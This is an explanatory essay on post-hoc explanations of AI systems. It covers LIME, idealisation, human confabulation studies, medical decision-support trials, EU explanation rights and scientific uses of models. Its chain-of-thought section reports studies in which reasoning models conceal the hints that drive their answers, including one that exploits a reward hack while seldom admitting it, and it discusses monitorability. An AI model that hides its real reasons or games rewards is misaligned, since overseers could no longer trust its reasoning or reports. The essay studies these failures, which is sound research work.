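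- An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
- So post-hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the two claims about explanation models but denies that those faults prevent understanding, because respected scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as though they didn't interact, which is false, and its predictions are only roughly right within certain limits. Yet students understand gases better after learning it.

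A deliberate falsehood of this kind is an *idealisation*. It can make a model simple enough to grasp and draw attention to one pattern among many. It can also signal which factors hardly matter, as when the gas law sets the effect of interactions to zero because it is negligible in ordinary conditions. Fleisher says LIME does the same when it greys out most of a photograph to show that only the animal's face affected the label.

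The comparison shows that a false explanation can provide understanding, so Rudin and others can't reject post-hoc methods just because they are inexact. It doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is more like the gas law than like the clerk's story about T-shirts. For example, a zero in the gas law flags that an effect is small, but a zero in LIME can mean that the part came eleventh when the user had asked for ten. With a large σ, LIME gives both of the alarm's sensors a coefficient of 0, although nothing else affects whether it rings.

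Fleisher says that we should judge explanation models by the same standards as scientific ones, including how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. He admits that many current uses may not meet those standards, partly because of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found. He claims only that nothing rules out success in principle. The gas law shows how much work remains. Scientists have measured where it breaks down and have a more accurate equation to use when it does, whereas a LIME explanation usually comes without measured limits or a more accurate alternative.

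### What makes a simplification acceptable

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also argues that understanding need not rest on literal truth. An underground map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way. But the map must have the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and a representation can be true enough for one purpose and not for another. The same map is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to walk between two stations.

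Páez holds that a suitable explanation model must fit the original closely enough, come with enough information about its limits, and make sense to the people who will use it. Simplifying an explanation tends to make it less accurate, so a company that wants it to be easy to read has a reason to sacrifice accuracy. Information about the explanation's limits keeps this from being deceptive. For example, the law school's line does not mislead an applicant who knows that it applies only near a score of 165.

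Some falsehoods are unacceptable even with a warning. Páez discusses an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which someone believes that vandals burned down their house when the cause was faulty wiring. That person doesn't understand why the house burned down. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed seems to understand the collapse, even though the theory is strictly false. The errors in Newton's physics are far too small to affect the engineer's explanation, whereas the homeowner is wrong about what caused the fire.

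The same test works for AI. People can simplify anything except the claim they want to draw from the explanation, and they need to check that claim against the original model. If a judge wants to know how a defendant's score would change with one fewer conviction, a surrogate can be wrong about many other things as long as it gets this right. But if the judge wants to know whether the formula uses race, a surrogate that uses race in place of age and criminal history is unacceptable, even if it predicts every score correctly.

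Nanda and colleagues found a true causal explanation for most of what their small network does when it adds numbers, so Páez goes too far in saying that machine learning cannot meet this stricter standard, even in principle. Nobody has a complete account of large models, though, so their users often have to settle for explanations that are only true enough.

Páez also doubts methods like LIME that leave the black box closed. Changing inputs and watching the outputs lets someone generalise from the cases they have tried, but Páez thinks genuine "what if" reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. This view understates what experiments can do when the question is narrow and the investigator can test it directly, but it is right about questions nobody has thought to test. Even correct Shapley values and counterfactuals for all four proper inputs would have given no reason to expect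 what the wiring fault does to network A.

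## Explanations that people and language models give of themselves

Many defences of post-hoc explanation rest on a comparison between machines and people. Nobody can follow how a judge's brain arrives at a verdict, but judges give reasons and people mostly accept them. If people can rely on one another without this knowledge, perhaps they can rely on machines in the same way.

Lipton writes that if people are interpretable at all, it is in the post-hoc sense, because we may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Journalists and social scientists have shown that when colleges attribute admissions decisions to virtues like "leadership" or "originality", these explanations often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Lipton warns that developers could end up training machines to give similarly misleading explanations.

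### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, go further and argue that demanding more transparency from AI than from people is a double standard. People who decide on loans or parole rely heavily on hunches and first impressions, and they are often wrong about their own motives. When they explain a decision, they give a few sentences about what they believed and wanted, and nobody asks for a record of their brain activity. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee said that regulators in fields like law, medicine and finance must be able to insist on more transparent AI, even if it is less accurate.

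Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument but sets it out clearly:

- Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
- If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
- So the worry is a mistake.

Zerilli later suggested, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that machine explanations will often be good enough if they take the form of reasons and track what the system does. They should also predict the system's decisions at least as well as people's reasons predict their own. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that current methods reveal a model's reasons at all. But even if they did, Zerilli would hold machine explanations to the standard of human ones, which psychologists have found can be surprisingly low.

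### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

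In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mother used it.

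Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked to explain a choice usually work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remembering what caused theirs. The best evidence comes from a study in which women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect ratings.

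In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| What the readers rated | Agreement between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Agreement between readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Her intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Her sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Her flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows people are aware of what influenced them only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

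These results don't show that people never know why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics have reanalysed the job-applicant data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses a person's decision process with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might correctly report thinking "this pair feels softer" without knowing that the pair's position caused the thought. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a job applicant find out whether her application's place in the pile affected the decision.

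### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

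People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked very different.

Most people explained the choice they hadn't made, and they sounded as confident and gave as much detail as when they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face, so a person's original reason can sometimes persist after the faces are switched.

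Choosing between strangers' faces matters much less than deciding on parole, and nobody normally swaps the outcome of a decision, so the experiment doesn't measure how often everyday explanations are false. But it shows that a confident, detailed explanation may have nothing to do with the choice, which is a problem for anyone who judges a machine's explanation by how convincing it sounds.

### What people's reasons are still good for

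Lipton points out that people who claim humans can't explain their actions still ask one another for explanations. A speaker at a conference in California can describe how submitting a paper led to the trip. Both speaker and listener know how conferences work, so the listener understands the explanation and could predict that the speaker would have stayed at home if the organisers had rejected the paper.

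Giving a reason also commits people to it. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she then hires someone with equally little experience, her colleagues will probably criticise her for being inconsistent. To avoid this, people try to act on the reasons they have given, which makes them more predictable.

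Later choice-blindness studies support this by showing that an explanation that was false at first can become true of a person's later decisions. People who had explained why they chose a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the same faces again. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people's views shifted towards the answer they had mistakenly defended, and the change could last a week, especially if they had given reasons.

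But this doesn't help the person affected by the first decision. If the recruiter really rejected the applicant because of her accent, she gains nothing when the recruiter starts to pay more attention to experience.

Peters argues that AI explanation systems don't have this effect. A LIME explanation, for example, doesn't change the model it describes. Chatbots are a partial exception, because an explanation becomes part of the input for later answers in the same conversation. A chatbot that says it rejected one CV for lack of experience may therefore apply the same rule to the next CV in that conversation. Another recruiter who opens a new conversation will normally get the same model without the earlier explanation in its input.

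### Carrying the one

Language models learn to explain things from text people have written, so their explanations can sound right for the same reason the outsiders' guesses did. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 95, which is the method children learn at school. This doesn't match the two paths researchers had traced inside the model, one for the last digit and one for the rough total.

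The explanation is a good justification for the answer, and a pupil could use it to check that 95 is right, but it is a false account of how the model calculated it. It also fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, because anyone who had never seen the model would have guessed that it carried the one.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce it. Language models can also write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, and companies now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and whatever it has written becomes input for the next step. It can therefore use a result it wrote down earlier, much as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper.

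But a model does not necessarily use the steps it writes. Suppose it works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, then 49. If someone changes the 21 to 20 and lets the model continue from there, the answer should become 47. If the model still answers 49, it may have noticed the mistake or may not have been using the written steps. Gurnee and colleagues found the numbers 21, 42 and 49 inside Opus 4.5 when it did this calculation, so a model can sometimes do the work without writing it down. A longer calculation may be too much to do internally, and the written steps would then matter more.

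Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023. They cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and reworded them. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the right answer after some of these changes. The paper also mentions Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests may measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how it works inside.

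### Do models mention the hints they use?

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out something important. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question. When the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice exam questions with added cues, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, while DeepSeek's comparable model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. A further experiment provided evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes models describe the influence of such cues less often.

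Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some were innocent, like a professor's opinion, while others suggested that the model had obtained the answers improperly. Because a model may change its answer by chance, the researchers had to estimate how many changes were due to the hint. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 4 switch to the other two options combined. About 2 switches to each option would then be due to chance, so the hint probably caused about 28 of the 30.

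When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The model learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several of these experiments, including one by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged almost all the harmful hints it was given but hardly any of the helpful ones.

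| Researchers | Type of hint | How often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Cue in an exam question | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of six types | 39% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful | Under 2% |

These figures all describe the same model, so it makes little sense to call DeepSeek-R1 faithful or unfaithful in general. An average can also mislead. If Cornish and Rogers had used equal numbers of harmful and helpful hints, their overall rate would have been just under half, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour with either kind.

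The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary questions, including pairs that can't both have the same answer. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments must be wrong. When it supports each answer with a different style of argument, it may be choosing the argument to fit the answer. Reasoning models still did this sort of thing, though less than other models.

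*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another possible gap, between a model's chain of thought and the answer it shows the user. The reasoning may mention a hint that the answer leaves out, and many people read only the answer.

Researchers now also ask how *monitorable* a model is, meaning how easily someone can detect important behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes work in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. Monitorability also varied sharply between model families.

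### Can models report what is happening inside them?

The model that described carrying the one was wrong about its own calculation, but models might describe other things about themselves accurately. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is a good way to test this. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a version of it in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 models questions about grammar and word choice, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to different sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

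Plunkett and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to choose between things like flats according to random preferences, which an outsider couldn't have guessed from common sense. For example, a model might give a lot of weight to natural light and very little to noise. The models could report their preferences fairly accurately without having been told them, and further training improved their reports. So a language model can sometimes report which factors matter in its decisions, though this is not the same as reporting how it combines them.

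In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested more directly whether models are aware of their internal activity. He found a pattern of activity that represented a concept, added it to a model's activity while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Sometimes it did so before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so in those cases it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

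In another of Lindsey's experiments, he made it look as though the model had answered a question with an irrelevant word. The model normally said that the word was a mistake. When he also added the concept for that word to the model's earlier activity, the model became more likely to say that it had meant to use the word, and sometimes made up a reason. This resembles choice blindness, except that the model seems to have checked its earlier activity, which Lindsey had altered, before accepting the word as its own.

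Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) suggest why models' reports might be accurate about some things and not others. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside Sonnet 4.5 changed what the model said about a passage's language but not the language it wrote in, so the activity behind its reports is partly separate from the activity that guides its writing. Numbers for the length of a line appeared in the word patterns only when someone asked about it. The model may have worked out that answer only because it was asked, as people may do when asked why they chose a pair of stockings.

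### Asking more of machines than of people

Zerilli and colleagues are right that human decision makers are less transparent than they seem, but that doesn't mean we should accept equally poor explanations from machines. If an employer discovers that interviewers' reasons hide discrimination, it should improve the interviews rather than let software discriminate in the same way.

Asking more of machines can also be reasonable because they make better experimental subjects. Nisbett and Wilson could see that position affected a group of 52 shoppers, but not whether it had affected any one of them. If a language model picks one of four identical job applications, an engineer can rerun it from the same starting point with the applications in different orders. If it always picks the last one, its explanation that it chose the candidate for excellent qualifications is wrong. No one can return a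 human recruiter to exactly the same state and repeat the decision.

Peters also warns that explanations in human terms may lead people to expect human commitments from machines. Someone who hears a recruiter say "I rejected her because she lacked experience" can reasonably expect the recruiter to apply that standard again. If software produces the same sentence, the user needs evidence that the software will apply that standard to the next applicant.

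The comparison with people shows that an explanation can be useful even if it leaves out the mechanism, as long as something besides its plausibility supports it, but it doesn't show that post-hoc explanation is all we can have. People relied on one another's stated reasons long before anyone knew what neurons were, and that wasn't evidence that it was impossible to find out how brains work.

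## What post-hoc explanations are good for

The value of an explanation that leaves out how an AI system works depends on what a person needs it for. A radiologist who uses the system wants to read X-rays correctly, and a rejected borrower wants to know what to do next. Neither necessarily needs to know how the system works. A biologist who hopes to learn from a network why proteins fold as they do may need to know how the network works, and much more.

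### Better decisions

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate what an opaque system does, but argues that they can still help doctors predict how the system will behave, make fewer mistakes when working with it, and justify their decisions. Its main evidence about mistakes is an experiment with radiologists.

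In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 radiologists in the United States whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All the radiologists saw the same AI system's score for each image, and a randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap of the regions that most affected the score. In a similar experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects.

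| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defects or lesions that people found and the share of sound boards or healthy X-rays that they passed. The heatmaps raised it by 4.7 percentage points for the radiologists, the figure Hatherley and colleagues cite. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. They passed about 68% of the 43 healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 77% with them, a difference of about four X-rays.

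Hatherley and colleagues also quote Senoner and colleagues as saying that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. That is true of the factory workers, but the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the wrong predictions than those without. The AI was wrong about only five X-rays, so this difference may be partly chance.

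The heatmaps seem to have made the radiologists agree with the AI more often. This helped because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. By agreeing more often, each radiologist gained about 4.4 correct answers on those 45 and lost about 0.3 on the other five. If the AI had been wrong about half the X-rays and the radiologists had reacted in the same way, the net gain would have been less than one correct answer instead of about four.

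A radiologist can benefit from a heatmap like this without knowing how the network works. It points to a spot on the X-ray, and the radiologist can judge what is there. A map that misrepresented the network but happened to mark the lesions would help just as much.

For the claim that explanations help people predict a system's behaviour, Hatherley and colleagues cite Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?* The experiment had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. Each person worked through 32 cases, making a prediction, seeing the AI's prediction, and then giving a final answer. Some people saw no explanation. The others saw one of four kinds:

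- how important each feature is to the model overall
- how much each feature contributed to this prediction
- similar past cases
- a counterfactual

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to improve people's understanding of the model, show them when it was uncertain, and help them trust it to the right degree. How well the explanations worked depended on how much people knew about the subject. In a pilot study, 83% said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Many of the explanations met none of these goals for forests, while the contributions of individual features did best for reoffending. The experiment therefore supports Hatherley and colleagues only for some explanations, given to people who already know something about the subject.

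Other results are less encouraging. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method with professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions. The analysts were most accurate, though slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Showing them the AI's score made them less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite this study as finding that explanations can make a team perform worse than it would without them, but the drop in accuracy came from showing the score.

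They also cite Vered and colleagues (2023) on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of looking for information themselves. Explanations did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. They also mention a study by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported trusting a system about as much after reading an explanation with no real content as after reading a genuine one.

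Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. In those cases, people could have improved their results by accepting every answer the AI gave. Bansal and colleagues looked for cases where a person and an AI together beat either one alone. They found some, but explanations didn't increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, which is close to what happened with the radiologists.

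Reviews of this research also find mixed results. Nitsche, Kühl, Vössing and their co-authors combined the results of many experiments and found that people did better with an AI's prediction and an explanation than on their own, but no better than with the prediction alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports the same pattern from a single experiment, in which the AI's accuracy best predicted how well people did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes 87 studies that compared people working with and without AI. The AI helped in 76 of them, but explanations and information about the AI's uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

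Some of the early optimism comes from how researchers measure success. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that results on an artificial task, such as guessing what the AI will say, did not predict results when people made real decisions. Nor did people's opinions of a system predict how well they performed with it.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage people to rely on AI too much, and suggest changing how people use them. For example, software could make doctors record their own diagnosis or wait 30 seconds before seeing the AI's. A hospital could also tell doctors who built a system, how reliable it is and which cases it tends to get wrong. This information may do more to justify a decision than a heatmap.

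### Finding faults

Someone looking for faults in a model needs an explanation that is faithful to it. A heatmap that highlights a lesion by chance can help a radiologist, but it would falsely reassure an engineer checking the model.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a case in which post-hoc explanations worked. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on held-out test images. But saliency maps highlighted the edges of some images and the small markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. The X-rays of infected and uninfected people had come from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source of an image.

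To test what the maps suggested, the researchers swapped the side markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected people. This changed the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

The researchers needed to know that side markers have nothing to do with lung disease, but not how the networks recognised a marker or combined it with other evidence. The saliency maps displayed markers and diseased tissue in the same way, so a person who didn't know the markers were irrelevant could have seen no problem in them.

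A cue that nobody suspects is much harder to find. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested three kinds of post-hoc explanation on models trained to rely on misleading cues planted in the pictures. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the problem to someone who didn't know which cue to look for, especially when the cue wasn't a visible object. For example, if a model has learned to respond to a blurred background, a saliency map has no single object to highlight. Some methods also pointed to a misleading cue that the model wasn't using.

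An engineer can use a suspicious explanation as a reason to run a test, but should not treat an innocent-looking one as evidence that the model is sound. Someone who suspects that a model relies on blur can blur some new pictures and see whether its answers change. When nobody has a suspicion to test, reverse engineering may be more useful, because it can reveal features that nobody was looking for.

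### Contesting a decision

A counterfactual gives a rejected applicant a target. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600, and an applicant scores 520. A chart of Shapley values might show that her short credit history lowered her score by 60 points, more than anything else did. If she waits until that penalty has gone, she will score 580 and the bank will reject her again. She could learn from a counterfactual that she would have got the loan with two more years of credit history *and* £3,000 more income.

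A counterfactual explanation can also give a rejected loan applicant grounds for a complaint. If the bank says that she needed an income of £30,000 and she already earns £32,000, someone has probably entered the wrong figure. Even a counterfactual that she can't act on may be useful. If she is told that she would have got the loan had she been ten years younger, she may have a claim for age discrimination.

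She can check these things without knowing the bank's formula. But the counterfactual holds only for the model that rejected her. If the bank retrains its model next month, she may earn the extra £3,000 and still not get the loan, unless the bank has promised to honour its earlier answer.

A change can also improve her score without making her more likely to repay. Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, can be described as counterfactuals that change the prediction but not the thing it is meant to predict. If the bank's model happens to favour people with two current accounts, opening a second account would get the applicant her loan, which may suit her but should concern the bank.

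European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

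The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their personal data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the customer can see.

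This comes close to asking for a faithful counterfactual. "Actually applied" seems to rule out plausible reasons that played no part in the decision, such as those Hadfield would accept. A surrogate model fitted to the company's past decisions might fail for the same reason. But a company that reruns its own model with a different income can truthfully report the result, even if its engineers don't understand the model.

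Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when they are harmed by decisions based on certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for credit and recruitment. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rule in the Austrian case, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision.

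Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the systems covered by Article 86, those duties are postponed until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it isn't obvious whether people can rely on it before then.

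### Learning about the world

Scientists often want to use a network to learn about something else, such as the weather or a disease. Duede points out that they don't necessarily need to understand the network to do this, because they can use one method to discover an idea and another to justify it. The mathematicians who studied knots got the idea of natural slope with a network's help, but they proved their theorem, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the network was right.

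An idea about nature usually can't be proved in this way. Suppose a biologist trains a network that predicts the behaviour of a cell almost perfectly, then obtains a faithful explanation of the network. It is tempting to conclude that the explanation also describes the cell. Oh and Jin argue that this doesn't follow:

- Reliability means that the network's predictions match what happens in the world.
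- Faithfulness means that the explanation matches the network.
- Neither means that the network works in the same way as the thing it predicts.

Suppose a cell becomes active when exactly one of two chemicals is present. Network A from the alarm example predicts the cell's behaviour perfectly in all four cases, and a faithful explanation of A would describe it as adding up the chemicals and cancelling the total when it reaches two. But the cell might compare the chemicals, as network B does. A biologist who assumed the cell works like A would then be wrong, even though the model is reliable and the explanation is faithful to it.

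More testing can sometimes help. The biologist could give the cell half a dose of each chemical, since A predicts that this will activate the cell and B predicts that it won't. But Oh and Jin argue that the problem would remain even if a network made the right prediction for every possible input, because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A biologist whose network happened to work like the cell would hold a true belief only by luck, since a biologist with the other network would have equally good evidence for a false one.

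Reverse engineering doesn't solve this problem either, because even a complete account of a network's circuits describes the network rather than what it models. Oh and Jin also consider building known causes into the network from the start, so that it has to share some of the structure of what it models. Scientists can then learn about the world from the network, but they supplied the built-in structure themselves.

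A reliable model and a faithful explanation can give scientists a hypothesis. Oh and Jin say that even this requires some outside knowledge, because the explanation may describe an accidental feature of the data, like the side markers on the X-rays. The hypothesis becomes worth investigating when it fits an existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested by experiment.

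In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists trying to learn from a model should worry less about opacity than about *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from people's medical records. She thinks that if scientists have good evidence for the link, they can gain some understanding of the disease without knowing how the network works.

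Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, agrees that networks can help, but sets a higher standard for explanation. Someone who understands why a storm happened has a correct explanation of it, has good reason to accept it, and can use it to work out what would have happened in other conditions. A forecaster who runs a weather network once and learns that a storm is coming has none of this. The network may have learned a law of nature or only a correlation, and the forecaster can't tell which. Good evidence that the network predicts storms correctly would reduce link uncertainty, but it wouldn't show which of the two the network had learned.

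Researchers sometimes find a law inside a network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained one on the orbits of planets and moons, then used a method that searches for formulas to show that the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation. However, Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws.

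Running a model many times can be more informative than a single prediction. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) trained a model to predict the Earth's surface temperature from the factors that warm or cool the planet. The model reproduced the observed warming when the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions was included, but the warming disappeared when that effect was left out. This is evidence that emissions are a cause of the warming, and obtaining it did not require looking inside the model.

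Beisbart adds that the method works only if the model has captured the real connection between emissions and temperature, and if emissions aren't standing in for some other cause that the model leaves out. Climate scientists can check this because they already know a lot about the climate. Even then, the result identifies one cause but not how it produces the warming.

Sullivan, Beisbart, and Oh and Jin disagree less than they first appear to. All think that an opaque model can suggest possible explanations, and Beisbart, like Oh and Jin, says that scientists must bring other knowledge to turn one into an established explanation. Results from most scientific instruments also need such knowledge. It is a mistake to treat a chart of Shapley values as the discovery itself, and a researcher may be tempted to do so when the chart agrees with what they already believed.

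### Trusting a system without an explanation

If people only want correct answers, they may not need any explanation. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea as *computational reliabilism*. On their view, people are justified in believing a computer's results if a reliable process produced them, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known results, checks that small changes in the method don't change the conclusion, the method's record of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

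AlphaFold2 is the best-known case in favour. This Google DeepMind network predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, far more than anyone has measured in a laboratory. Nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a structure, but people can compare its predictions with measured structures. In 2020 it did extremely well in a competition where entrants predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

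In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen finds this kind of reliance troubling. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check themselves, and they do so by trusting colleagues who understand the work and can take responsibility for it. If nobody understands an AI system, there is no such colleague, and Koskinen calls the reliance "blind".

Ortmann (2025) replies in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists don't need anyone to understand everything AlphaFold2 has learned. They need good evidence that it is reliable for the kind of protein they are studying, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. This seems right as far as it goes, since a biologist can hold a colleague responsible for a badly designed test even if neither can explain the network. Zakharova claims more boldly that the principles AlphaFold uses count as scientific knowledge,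 although they are opaque to humans, because the scientific community as a whole can use them. But a community can use a principle successfully without any of its members understanding it.

The main objection to relying on a track record is that it gives little evidence of how a system will perform in new conditions. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen tests. If its true error rate were above 0.3%, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing this, so people can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for cases drawn from the same source as the tests. The COVID-19 networks also had good test results at first, but they performed worse at other hospitals.

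Even a partial explanation can help people predict where a system will fail. Someone who knows that a network relies on the side markers in X-rays can predict that it will fail on images from a hospital that uses different markers, before any patient is misdiagnosed. A track record can't provide that warning. A fuller account of the mechanism would let people anticipate more of these failures, so it is worth continuing to study even systems that already work well.

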